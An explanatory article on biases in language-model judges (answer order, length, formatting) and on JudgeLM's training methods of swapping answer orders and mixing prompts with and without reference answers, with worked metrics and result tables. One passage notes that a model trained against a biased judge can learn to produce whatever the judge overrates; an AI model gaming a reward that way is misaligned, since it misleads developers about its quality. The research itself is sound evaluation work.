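# Training language-model judges on data built to counter their biases: swapped answer orders, dropped references and perturbed answers

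## What generative judges are and how their biases are measured

A generative judge is a language model that reads a question and one or more answers to it, then writes a verdict on how good they are. Developers use such judges for tasks that have no answer key, such as essays, advice and open-ended conversation, because human graders are slow and expensive. The verdicts depend partly on things unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers in the prompt, their length and whether they have headings. Since 2023 several groups have tried to train these biases out of judges with data built to counter them, for example pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better.

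In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and ran an early systematic test of it. They collected six models' answers to MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions they had written, and compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of 58 human graders. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human agreed on 85% of votes, while two humans agreed on 81%. The experiments also revealed position and length bias.

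### Kinds of judge and what they are for

In pairwise judging, the model reads a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer judging, it reads one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. The number of pairs grows quickly as chatbots are added, so comparing every pair among ten chatbots takes 45 judgments per question, while scoring each answer separately takes only ten. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

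Either kind of prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps when the judge would otherwise accept a mistake in the answers it is judging. On ten math questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When it first solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference, the number fell to 3 of 20.

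A prompted judge is a general-purpose model instructed through its prompt, with no special training for judging. A fine-tuned judge has been trained further on examples of judging, often labeled by a stronger model, known as the teacher. Zheng and colleagues made an early attempt at fine-tuning a judge with Vicuna-13B, an open model. When prompted, it picked the same answer in both orders on at most 16.2% of pairs; after training on 20,000 human votes, it did so on 65.0%. Part of the gain probably came from a simpler output format. The prompted model failed to give a readable verdict in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt, whereas the trained version only had to choose among three labels.

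Some reward models are a different kind of judge that reads a question and an answer and returns only a numerical score. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes them as taking little compute to run but unable to explain why one answer beats another. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes hybrids that write a critique and then add a numerical score. A model that scores each answer separately never sees two answers together, so their order can't bias it, but it can still overrate long or attractively formatted answers.

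Developers use a judge's verdicts mainly to rank models and to train them. To rank chatbots, a developer runs many of them through the same questions and reports how often each one wins. For training, *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge reads a question, a model's output and a criterion, and answers true or false. The output receives a fixed reward if the judge answers true and nothing otherwise, and a training algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely.

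A judge's bias does more damage when the judge is used to train a model than when it only ranks answers, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. Very little data is needed to create such a bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model that outputs only a score, using preference data from which every answer containing a list had been removed. The reward model chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs, which is close to chance. When examples favouring lists made up 0.7% of the training data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

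### Position, length, layout and format bias

Position bias means favouring an answer because it comes first or second. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, and each time called the first one more detailed.

Length bias means favouring the longer answer whatever its quality. To test for it, the same group took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of every item. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

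Layout bias is a judge's tendency to favour answers with headings, bold type or lists. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it beauty bias in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. In their illustration, one answer correctly says in plain text that 0.9 is greater than 0.11. The judge prefers the other answer, which says the reverse under a bold heading, "Analysis Summary".

Papers use "format bias" for two unrelated problems. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) use it to describe a judge that works well only in the prompt format it was trained on. For example, a judge trained on prompts without reference answers gives worse verdicts when a reference answer is added, even though it then has more information. Zhang and colleagues use the term for layout bias, the preference for bold type, lists, links and emojis. A judge could have either problem without the other, and a fix for one might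 not work for the other.

A bias also differs from an ordinary mistake. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an arithmetic error; it wasn't misled by an irrelevant feature. Zhou and colleagues complain that earlier benchmarks mixed up the two, which makes a weak judge look biased.

### The measures, worked through on 100 pairs

In an invented set of 100 pairs of answers, humans have chosen one answer as better in every pair. A judge reads each pair in both orders. It picks the better answer both times on 66 pairs, the worse answer both times on 14, whichever answer comes first on 16, and whichever comes second on 4. In the original order, the better answer comes first in half the pairs of each group.

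The judge is therefore right on 66 + 8 + 2 = 76 pairs in the original order. Suppose a teacher model also labelled the pairs and got 10 wrong, and the judge repeats 7 of those 10 mistakes. The judge and teacher are both right on 73 pairs and both wrong on 7. Now suppose someone pads the worse answer in every pair with filler, and 19 of the judge's 76 correct verdicts become wrong.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
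|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Verdicts that match the human label | 76% |
| Agreement with the teacher | Verdicts that match the teacher's label | 80% |
| Consistency | Pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders | 80% |
| Bias toward first | Pairs on which the verdict shifts toward whichever answer comes first | 16% |
| Bias toward second | Pairs on which the verdict shifts toward whichever answer comes second | 4% |
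| Delta bias | Gap between the two bias rates | 12 points |
| Bias sensitivity rate (BSR) | Initially correct verdicts that turn wrong after someone adds a biasing feature | 19/76 = 25% |

Agreement with the teacher is higher than accuracy here because the judge has copied some of the teacher's errors. Fine-tuning can teach a judge these errors, so a high agreement figure may overstate its accuracy when the teacher also wrote the test labels.

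The consistency rate and the two bias rates add up to 100% (80 + 16 + 4), because on any pair the verdict either stays with the same answer or shifts with the order. Zhu and colleagues count a change to or from a tie as bias, so an answer that wins when shown first but only ties when shown second adds to the bias toward the first answer. Unreadable verdicts need a separate percentage. When Zheng and colleagues showed Claude-v1 pairs of very similar answers, 23.8% of its verdicts were consistent, 75.0% favoured the first answer, none favoured the second, and 1.2% were malformed.

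None of these figures means much alone. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, with both bias rates at zero, but if the longer answer is worse in all 100 pairs, the judge's accuracy is also zero. A judge that leans toward the first answer on 20 pairs and the second on another 20 has a delta bias of zero, even though its consistency is only 60%.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) count repeating a verdict when shown the identical prompt again as part of a judge's "consistency". A judge that always answers "A" passes that test perfectly but has the worst possible position bias. Repeat runs are still useful, because some changes in verdict between answer orders are noise. The measure of instability in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) is designed to count both noise and position bias. In *Judging the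 Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead check that a judge gives stable answers to repeated prompts before they attribute its changes between orders to position bias.

A judge's measured consistency depends on the test pairs as well as the judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, which was closer in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated judge will often reverse its choice on close pairs. So if one judge scores 80% on one test set and another scores 90% on a different set, the scores are very little evidence of which judge is better. Testing a judge on the same pairs before and after training gives much safer evidence that the training helped.

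BSR, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, gets round part of the problem with weak judges by looking only at pairs the judge got right to begin with:

BSR = (verdicts right before and wrong after) ÷ (verdicts right before)

BSR misses position bias toward the second answer. Zhou and colleagues start with the better answer in first place and then move the worse one there. In the invented example, the judge would start with 66 + 16 = 82 correct verdicts and lose 16 of them, for a BSR of 19.5%. The 4 pairs on which it picks whichever answer comes second would go from wrong to right, which BSR doesn't count. A judge biased only toward the second answer would therefore have a BSR of zero, the best possible score.

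### Judging every pair twice

Position bias can be countered without training, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023. They ran the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and declared a winner only if the same answer won both times. Any disagreement counted as a tie. They also mention an option that takes less computation, which is to assign positions at random and let the bias average out over many pairs.

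This method requires a second call for every pair, and it loses some correct verdicts. The judge in the example would end up with 66 correct verdicts, 14 wrong ones and 20 ties. Its decided verdicts would be right 82.5% of the time, up from 76%, but a single call would have judged 10 of the tied pairs correctly.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. Soumik (2026) tried it on five prompted judges in *Judging the Judges*. Agreement with human labels on 400 MT-bench comparisons rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though only one gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Calling a tie can be correct on MT-bench, where the human labels include ties, but never on LLMBar.

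Judging twice also does not correct the other biases. If a judge prefers the longer answer, it will usually prefer it in both orders, and the agreement between the two calls makes a bad verdict look reliable. In Soumik's tests, judging twice changed the preference for formatted text over plain prose by no more than 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhu and colleagues call the method a compromise because it leaves the judge itself unchanged, and they propose training on swapped answers so that a single call is enough.

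### Three ways to train a judge

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the field began with prompting, then moved to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and more recently to reinforcement learning. The methods differ mainly in what each training example must contain.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on judging prompts paired with finished verdicts, adjusting its weights to make those verdicts more probable. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call it the most widely used approach for judges in *From Generation to Judgment*. Its weakness is that the model also learns to reproduce any bias in the verdicts.

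Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with one output in each pair marked as better. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, and needs no separate reward model. For a judge, the pair can be a sound verdict and a faulty one.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge writes several verdicts on the same prompt and a rule scores each one, for instance 1 for naming the right answer and 0 for naming the wrong one. Training makes verdicts that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The rule needs only the correct label, so the training data don't have to include written verdicts for the judge to copy.

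## JudgeLM: swapping the order of answers in training

JudgeLM is a set of three fine-tuned judges that Zhu and colleagues released in October 2023 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained the judges partly on pairs of answers in reversed order, with the verdict changed to match, a method they call swap augmentation. In their experiment, it eliminated about a fifth of the verdicts that depended on answer order, although a short calculation suggests that it should remove position bias altogether.

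### The data and the judges

To build the dataset, Zhu and colleagues sampled 105,000 questions and tasks from four public collections. They gathered answers from 11 open models, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, and added the collections' own reference answers. For each question they drew two answers at random and asked GPT-4 to score each from 1 to 10 and then explain the scores. They kept 5,000 questions for testing and used the other 100,000 for training. The training judgments cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each.

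The judges are Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, trained on three passes through the data. Much of what they learned was how to give scores in the required format. Without this training, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the test questions, while the trained judges always produced one.

JudgeLM writes its two scores on the first line and its reasons afterwards. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores mean a tie. A user who only wants the verdict can stop the model after the two scores. On eight A100 GPUs, the 7B judge takes 3 minutes to judge 5,000 answer pairs without reasons and 50 minutes with them.

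The drawback is that the judge gives its reasons after the scores, so the reasons can't affect them. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to categorize a list of four flowers. One answer sorts them into types such as shrub and annual, and the other only repeats the list. A judge trained without the swap gave 8 to whichever answer came first and 6 to the other. When the bare list came first, the judge's stated reasons were that it was concise and accurate and that the other answer's categories were not common in horticulture.

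### One training example, swapped

Another example in the paper asks for an acronym using the letters ABCDEF. The first answer is "FIDE" and the second is "A Better Comprehension of Digital Education Fund". GPT-4 scored them 2 and 10, explaining that the first left out most of the letters while the second used them all.

To swap this example, a program first exchanges the two answers in the prompt. It then changes the score line from "2 10" to "10 2". Finally, it replaces every "Assistant 1" in the reasons with "Assistant 2" and vice versa, because otherwise the reasons would refer to the wrong answers. The question stays the same, and nobody has to pay for a second GPT-4 judgment.

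The last edit is easy to get wrong. In the swapped version that Zhu and colleagues print, one "Assistant 1" was not renumbered, so the reasons attribute the "FIDE" mistake to Assistant 1 and then give the low score to Assistant 2. The error may be only in the figure, or it may also be in the training data. The swap-trained judge makes a similar mistake on the flower question. When the bare list comes first, it correctly scores the answers 2 and 8, but its reasons begin by calling Assistant 1's answer the more helpful one. JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, so this confusion can't change the verdict, though it would be more worrying in a judge that reasons first.

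### Why the swap should work

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe position bias with a formula that goes back to a 1977 statistical model of paired comparisons. Let p be the probability that a judge prefers answer X to answer Y. Then

logit p = d + a·b

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and d is how much better the judge finds X than Y on content. The number a is +1 if X comes first and −1 if X comes second. The position bias is b, which is positive for a judge that favours the first answer and negative for one that favours the second.

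If d = 1 and b = 1, the judge prefers X 88% of the time when X comes first, but only 50% when X comes second. With b = 0, it would prefer X 73% of the time in either order.

Judges differ a lot in b. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits a similar position term to three prompted judges on SummEval, a set of text summaries, with negative values indicating a preference for the second answer. The estimates are −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent verdicts once ties were left out. It chose the second answer both times in 794 of them and the first answer both times in only one. JudgeLM, by contrast, mostly favors the first answer. Swapping the answers in training doesn't require knowing the direction of the bias beforehand.

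Now train the judge on the same pair in both orders. Let y be 1 if the label says X is better and 0 if it says Y is. The standard training loss for one example is log(1 + e^z) − y·z, where z is the logit, so the loss for the two copies together is

L(b) = log(1 + e^(d+b)) + log(1 + e^(d−b)) − 2·y·d

The last term contains the label but not b, because the +b from one copy cancels the −b from the other. Changing the sign of b only swaps the first two terms, so L(b) = L(−b). Each term is also convex (bowl-shaped), and so is their sum. A convex function that is symmetric around zero has its lowest point there, so the best value of b is 0, meaning no preference for either position, whatever the label and whatever d. In the example above, if X is the better answer, the loss is 0.82 with b = 1 and 0.63 with b = 0.

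Two copies of each pair aren't strictly necessary. Reversing a randomly chosen half of the examples gives the same loss on average. Even unswapped data will push b toward zero if the answers are in random order and the labels don't depend on that order.

Cai and colleagues work out exactly when comparisons are enough to separate b from quality. If X always appears before Y and the judge always picks X, either b or a difference in quality could explain the result. Comparing one pair in both orders is enough to separate the two. A cycle of three comparisons, with X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, is also enough, because the three quality differences add up to zero and the three logits therefore add up to 3b.

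JudgeLM's pairs were drawn at random, so the data probably contained this information even without the swap. The swap should therefore help most when there are few training examples, or when the teacher's position bias has affected the labels.

### Where the argument fails

The formula uses the same b for all pairs. A real judge may favour the first answer to one question and the second answer to another, so b should be a function of the question and the answers. The calculation still works for each training pair separately, so a position effect of zero is still best for each one. But if training pushes a single b to zero, it is zero for every pair, whereas a function can be zero on the training pairs and nonzero on new ones.

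JudgeLM's results suggest that its position effects vary. If a judge had a constant positive b and no randomness in its output, all of its order-dependent verdicts would favour the first answer. But every version of JudgeLM for which Zhu and colleagues report both bias rates has some verdicts that shift toward the first answer and some toward the second. On common-sense questions, the 33B judge's verdicts shifted toward the first answer on 7.25% of pairs (roughly 25) and toward the second on 2.32% (fewer than 10). On writing questions, they shifted toward the first on 3.25% and toward the second on 4.39%, a gap small enough to be noise.

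Shi and colleagues tested 15 prompted judges on 22 tasks and found that position bias varied significantly between tasks and depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers. The second finding is limited evidence against a constant b, because a constant b would also change the verdict only on close pairs, where d is smaller than b. Some of the variation between tasks could have the same cause.

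Training may also stop well short of the optimum. A pair shown in both orders changes b in proportion to the slope of L, σ(d+b) − σ(d−b), where σ turns a logit back into a probability. With b = 1, this slope is 0.46 for a pair the judge rates as equal (d = 0) and 0.016 for a pair with an obvious winner (d = 5). Close pairs therefore provide nearly all of the correction, and a dataset full of easy pairs will hardly reduce the bias. JudgeLM's training also spreads its loss over every word of the reasons, although the verdict depends on just two numbers.

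Shuffling has also been tested in reranking, where a language model sorts a list of search results. According to *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), a model trained without shuffling did much worse on relevant items near the end of its input. Training on randomly shuffled lists reduced the drop but did not remove it. Deliberately spreading the training examples over all positions worked better than random shuffling.

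The calculation also guarantees nothing about unfamiliar inputs. Zhu and colleagues test JudgeLM mainly on pairs from the same question collections and the same 11 models as the training data. When they hid a reference answer inside 400 words of other text, the 33B judge went from almost no position bias to favouring the second answer by 5 points.

Finally, swapping the answers preserves the teacher's mistakes. GPT-4 changed its verdict with the answer order on about 14% of JudgeLM's test pairs. If it did so equally often on the training pairs, about one training label in seven depends on the order in which GPT-4 saw the answers. Suppose GPT-4 picks the second answer in a close pair only because it came second. The swapped copy puts that answer first and still labels it the winner. This breaks the connection between label and position, as intended, but the judge now trains on the same unreliable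 label in both orders. Any bias GPT-4 has toward longer answers also carries over into both copies.

One remedy is to check the labels before swapping. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) take an answer that meets or fails some criterion and have one model write a second answer meant to get the opposite label. Another model then judges the pair in both orders. The researchers keep the pair only if both verdicts match the intended label, and they train on both orders, citing JudgeLM. This takes two judgments per pair instead of one. It may also leave fewer close pairs, which correct b fastest, because a model is most likely to contradict itself on them. Their finished judge scores one answer at a time, so their results don't show whether the check reduces position bias.

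### What the swap achieved

The table below gives the main results on JudgeLM's 5,000 test questions, without reference answers. "Plain" judges used none of the paper's special methods. The "full" method combines the swap with training on examples both with and without reference answers.

| Judge | Training | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
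| 7B | 3,500 plain | 75.87% | 73.45% | 19.83% | 6.72% |
| 7B | 3,500 with swap | 76.51% | 78.89% | 15.34% | 5.77% |
| 7B | 10,000 plain | 78.89% | 78.25% | 17.30% | 4.45% |
| 7B | 100,000 plain | 83.71% | 82.62% | 12.31% | 5.07% |
| 7B | 100,000 full | 81.11% | 83.57% | not reported | not reported |
| 13B | 100,000 plain | 85.87% | 83.01% | 11.53% | 5.46% |
| 13B | 100,000 full | 84.33% | 85.01% | not reported | not reported |
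| 33B | 3,500 plain | 85.38% | 85.16% | 9.34% | 5.50% |
| 33B | 100,000 plain | 90.06% | 87.93% | 6.85% | 5.22% |
| 33B | 100,000 full | 89.03% | 91.36% | 5.55% | 3.09% |
| GPT-4 | prompted only | – | 85.82% | 6.10% | 8.10% |

The first two rows give the cleanest test of the swap. Consistency rose by 5.44 points, or about 270 of the 5,000 pairs, which is far too many to be explained by the choice of test questions. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by only 0.64 points, which could easily be noise. Zhu and colleagues give one figure per setting and don't report how much results vary between training runs. However, they repeated the comparison with LLaMA-7B as the starting model, and consistency rose from 69.59% to 73.50% and agreement from 71.30% to 72.41%.

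If the swapped run had more training examples, that alone would help. The paper and its appendix don't make clear whether it did. The training command that Zhu and colleagues published with their code has a "swap ratio" of 0.5, which suggests that the program swaps the answers in a random half of the examples and leaves the total number unchanged. If the ablation used the same setting, the comparison is fair.

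Training with swapped answers made the judge more consistent overall, but it still favoured the first answer about 2.7 times as often as the second, compared with about 3.0 times before. If training had driven a single b close to zero, the two rates should have become nearly equal.

### More data, bigger models

Training on 3,500 examples with the swap gave slightly better consistency than training on 10,000 without it (78.89% against 78.25%) and a smaller gap between the two bias rates (9.57 points against 12.85). But agreement with GPT-4 was 2.4 points higher with the larger dataset. At 4 cents per judgment, the extra 6,500 examples would have cost about $260. So the swap is well worth using where labels are scarce or come from human experts. Where a teacher model supplies them this cheaply, a developer might as well use the swap and buy more data too.

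Size made a bigger difference than either. A plain 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples was more consistent than a plain 7B judge trained on 100,000. The starting model also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Vicuna with the newer LLaMA2-chat in the full 7B judge, consistency without references rose from 83.57% to 85.17%, a larger gain than the full method had added at that size.

In the plain judges, nearly all the improvement from more data and larger models came from a lower bias toward the first answer. The 33B judge's bias toward the second answer stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%, whether it trained on 3,500 examples or 100,000. This fits the idea that the starting model has a general bias toward the first answer, which ordinary training gradually reduces, and other position effects that vary from pair to pair and are harder to reduce.

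At 100,000 examples, the full method was more consistent than plain training by 0.95 points for the 7B judge, 2.00 for the 13B and 3.43 for the 33B, but agreement with GPT-4 fell by 2.60, 1.54 and 1.03 points. The settings appear to match, with the same test questions and models and no reference answers at test time. But these differences can't be attributed to the swap alone, because the full method also changes how the judge trains on references. The 7B gain in consistency amounts to fewer than 50 pairs and might not have appeared in a second training run.

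Mixing in training examples with references is a likely reason for the lower agreement. The published command also sets the ratio for dropping references to 0.5, so the full judges were probably trained on only about half as many examples in the format of this test. Plain judges lose 2.28, 1.48 and 1.22 points of agreement when their training data shrink from 100,000 examples to 30,000. Halving the relevant data should lower agreement by less than that, but it could explain much of the drop.

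Some of the lost agreement might not be a loss of accuracy, though the bias rates offer little support for this. GPT-4's labels contain some position bias, and a plain judge can score well by imitating it, whereas swapping the answers in training removes that option. But GPT-4 leans toward the second answer, while the plain judges lean toward the first.

Zhu and colleagues overstate JudgeLM's lead over other fine-tuned judges. They write that JudgeLM-7B beats Auto-J, a 13B judge from another group, on every measure, but their table shows Auto-J slightly ahead on consistency without references, at 84.34% against 83.57%. Auto-J's agreement with GPT-4 is much lower, however.

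### The student and its teacher

The full 33B judge had a consistency of 91.36%, higher than the 85.82% of GPT-4, which had written its training labels. The bias-countering methods explain only part of this lead. A 33B judge trained without them reached 87.93%, and was already ahead of GPT-4 at 86.40% with as few as 10,000 training examples. A judge can be more consistent than the model that labelled its training data if some of that model's reversals are random, because training on many labels averages them out. JudgeLM also had an easier task than GPT-4 because it had trained on the same kinds of questions and answers it was tested on.

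GPT-4's verdict depends on the order in 14.2% of pairs, compared with 8.6% for the 33B judge. Yet GPT-4, the teacher, is fairer as measured by delta bias, the gap between the two bias rates, which is 2.00 points for GPT-4 and 2.46 for the 33B judge. GPT-4's gap is smaller because its errors are split more evenly between the two positions. The plain 33B judge has an even smaller gap, at 1.63 points. The full method lowered both of its bias rates but lowered the smaller one by more, which widened the gap.

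Comparisons with people are needed to tell whether the student is also more accurate than GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues took one human annotator's labels on their own test set as correct, and found that the 33B judge matched 90.72% of them, GPT-4 84.48% and a second human 79.82%. The annotators appear to have been the authors. Zhu and colleagues also report that they checked and relabelled the whole test set by hand, but this probably doesn't affect the agreement figures in the table, because the first version of the paper gives the same figures for JudgeLM and doesn't mention this step when describing the dataset.

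The test set of PandaLM, an earlier fine-tuned judge, provides a more independent check. It has 999 examples with labels from three people. JudgeLM-33B agreed with the human labels on 75.18% of them, GPT-4 on 66.47% and JudgeLM-7B on 65.07%. This is good evidence that the largest JudgeLM model can beat GPT-4, its teacher, though the GPT-4 figure comes from the PandaLM paper, so the prompts may have been different. The procedure that Zhu and colleagues describe for this test set also judges every pair twice, so the results don't show whether a single call is enough after swap augmentation, as intended.

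### Reasons before scores

Since JudgeLM's reasons tend to justify scores it has already written, Zhu and colleagues tried having the 7B judge, trained without the swap, reason first. Agreement with GPT-4 barely changed, from 75.87% to 75.54%, while consistency rose from 73.45% to 74.39%. Delta bias fell from 13.11 points to 4.50, and they conclude that reasoning first can reduce position bias.

Having the judge give its reasons before its scores mostly shifted its bias from the first answer to the second. Bias toward the first answer fell from 19.83% to 15.05%, but bias toward the second rose from 6.72% to 10.56%. The share of verdicts that depended on the order hardly changed, from 26.6% to 25.6%. Training with swapped answer orders, by contrast, reduced both biases. Zhu and colleagues kept the scores first, mainly so that users can skip the reasons when they need only a verdict.

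## JudgeLM: training with and without reference answers

Swapping the order of the answers in training can reduce position bias, but it can't give the judge facts it lacks. A judge that doesn't know the answer to a question can't reliably grade other models' answers to it. Zhu and colleagues call this lack of knowledge "knowledge bias". Their remedy, reference support, puts a reference answer in the judge's prompt, both in training and in use. They found that a judge trained only with references, or only without them, could do badly on the other kind of prompt, so they trained on a mix of both, a method they call reference drop.

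### Giving the judge the answer

One example question in the paper is which of seven companies mainly sell cloud software and which make semiconductors. The first answer classifies most of them correctly but gets Google wrong, leaves out Zscaler and includes a false sentence calling Intel and AMD cloud-software companies. The second answer consists of that sentence alone. A judge with no reference scored the answers 2 and 8, while a judge trained with reference support and given a reference in the prompt scored them 8 and 3.

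This is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it looks. When the first judge criticizes the first answer, it correctly writes that Intel and AMD are not cloud-software companies, but a few lines later it praises the second answer for saying that they are. The judge had already written its scores, so it may simply have been defending a bad score. The judge with the reference reached a better verdict, but it also made mistakes in its reasons. It credits the first answer with classifying Zscaler and overlooks the false sentence about Intel and AMD.

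To build the training data, Zhu and colleagues collected a reference answer for every question and had GPT-4 judge every pair of answers again, this time with the reference. They report that GPT-4's scores and judgments differed on most examples, and conclude that references greatly affect its verdicts. That conclusion may be too strong, because they don't say how often the winner changed. On a scale of 1 to 10, a score can move from 8 to 7 without changing the winner, and GPT-4 may also vary a little when it reads an identical prompt twice.

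The second round of judgments was still worth having. If a developer added references to the prompts but kept the old labels, the labels wouldn't depend on the references, so training would do little to teach the judge to use them.

### A different reference, a different verdict

Once a judge has learned to follow references, a user can change its verdict by changing the reference, without retraining the judge. The paper's example is a riddle that asks how many birds are left on a tree after someone shoots one of five. JudgeLM compared two answers, four and none. It scored them 10 and 1 when given a reference in which four birds remain, and 3 and 10 when given one in which the noise frightened the others away.

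Zhu and colleagues present this as a way to adapt the judge to different preferences, but a judge that follows any reference will also follow a wrong one. In its second verdict, JudgeLM first works out that four birds would remain, then marks down the answer "four" because it doesn't match the reference.

Some evidence suggests that JudgeLM can use references on unfamiliar tasks. On MM-Vet, a set of questions about images, the judge compares a model's answer with a reference text. JudgeLM-33B agreed with human graders on 91.74% of answers, compared with 86.70% for GPT-4 with no worked examples in its prompt and 95.58% for GPT-4 with seven. However, checking an answer against a known solution is easier than judging an essay.

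The reference also has to be easy to find. When Zhu and colleagues hid it among 200 words of other text, the 33B judge's consistency fell to 90.48%, below the 91.36% it reached with no reference. With 400 words, consistency fell to 89.00%. A user who has only a long document containing the answer might do better to leave the document out, or to extract the relevant passage first.

### Format bias goes mostly one way

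JudgeLM's two prompt templates are nearly identical. The version with a reference has an extra block of text between the question and the first answer, and it asks for scores "based on the reference answer". These small differences can be enough to cause format bias.

JudgeLM gives the example of a request for one sentence describing the Mona Lisa. The first answer is long and repetitive, and ends with advice about pets. The second says only that Leonardo da Vinci made the painting. Without a reference, a judge trained without references scored the first answer 4 and the second 7. When given a reference, the same judge scored the first answer 8 and the second 2, and didn't mention the advice about pets.

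Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by training 7B judges on 3,500 examples each and testing them on prompts with and without reference answers. The table includes the judge trained with reference drop.

| Tested | Trained | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With references | With references | 80.15% | 81.23% | 11.55% | 7.22% |
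| With references | Without references | 73.09% | 67.75% | 29.44% | 2.81% |
| With references | Reference drop | 80.35% | 81.24% | 11.48% | 7.28% |
| Without references | Without references | 75.87% | 73.45% | 19.83% | 6.72% |
| Without references | With references | 75.69% | 73.40% | 20.89% | 5.71% |
| Without references | Reference drop | 76.86% | 77.13% | 17.30% | 5.57% |

When given a reference answer, a judge trained without reference answers scores 7.06 points lower on agreement and 13.48 points lower on consistency than a judge trained with them. It also does worse than it did with no reference, when its consistency was 73.45%. This suggests it isn't just ignoring the reference, since that would have left its consistency about the same.

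When tested without references, the judge trained with them scores within 0.2 points of the judge trained without them on both agreement and consistency. Zhu and colleagues write that judges trained without references perform poorly with them "and vice versa", but their figures don't support the "vice versa". The judge trained with references does score lower when it has none, but any judge that needed the information would too. The fair comparison is therefore with a judge trained for the same prompt.

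JudgeLM's explanation is that training with references teaches a judge to rely on outside information, while training without them teaches it to rely on its own knowledge. If that were the full explanation, taking the reference away should hurt too. Perhaps adding a reference does more harm because it gives the judge a third answer-like text that it has never learned to handle, while removing one leaves nothing unfamiliar in the prompt. The judge may be treating the reference partly as support for the first answer, which comes right after it. When a judge trained without references is given one, bias toward the first answer rises from 19.83% to 29.44%, while bias toward the second falls from 6.72% to 2.81%. Moving the reference below both answers would be an easy test of this guess.

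Fine-tuning may not cause all of the difficulty. GPT-3.5, which had no special training as a judge, also became less consistent when Zhu and colleagues gave it references. Its consistency fell from 68.89% to 62.94%, while PandaLM's fell from 74.78% to 55.39% and Auto-J's from 84.34% to 82.84%.

The agreement scores with and without references are hard to compare. GPT-4 labelled the pairs separately in each format, so a score of 80.15% in one and 75.87% in the other presumably measure agreement with different labels. The reference is also sometimes one of the two answers being judged, because Zhu and colleagues put it in the same pool as the models' answers. If each of the 12 answers was equally likely to be drawn, about one pair in six contains the reference. On those pairs, a judge shown the reference only has to spot the matching text. Comparing judges tested in the same format avoids both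 problems.

### Mixing the two formats

Reference drop uses two versions of every training example. One includes a reference answer and the verdict GPT-4 gave after seeing it, while the other omits the reference and includes the verdict GPT-4 gave without it. For each example, a program selects the version without the reference with probability r, and otherwise selects the version with it. Dropping the reference also means switching to the verdict GPT-4 gave without it, because the judge would otherwise have to reproduce a verdict that may depend on facts it can't see.

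The average training loss is then

L = (1 − r)·L(with reference) + r·L(without reference)

The judge trains only with references when r = 0, only without them when r = 1, and on a mix of both formats for values in between. The prompt indicates the format, so a sufficiently flexible model doesn't have to get worse at one format to get better at the other. With limited data, though, r determines how much training each format gets.

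Zhu and colleagues don't report the value of r. Their published training command uses 0.5 for the full dataset, but they don't say whether the experiment in the table used the same setting. If it did, the judge was trained on roughly 1,750 examples of each kind. A developer who chooses in advance which references to drop needs only one GPT-4 judgment per question, so mixing the formats need not take more judgments than using either alone.

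When the test included references, reference drop scored only 0.20 points higher on agreement and 0.01 higher on consistency than training with references throughout. When the test had no references, it scored 1.17 points higher on agreement and 3.73 higher on consistency, or about 60 and 190 of the 5,000 pairs. Reference drop also raised consistency well above the mismatched judge's, from 67.75% to 81.24%, but training with references throughout achieves almost the same improvement, so it isn't specific to reference drop.

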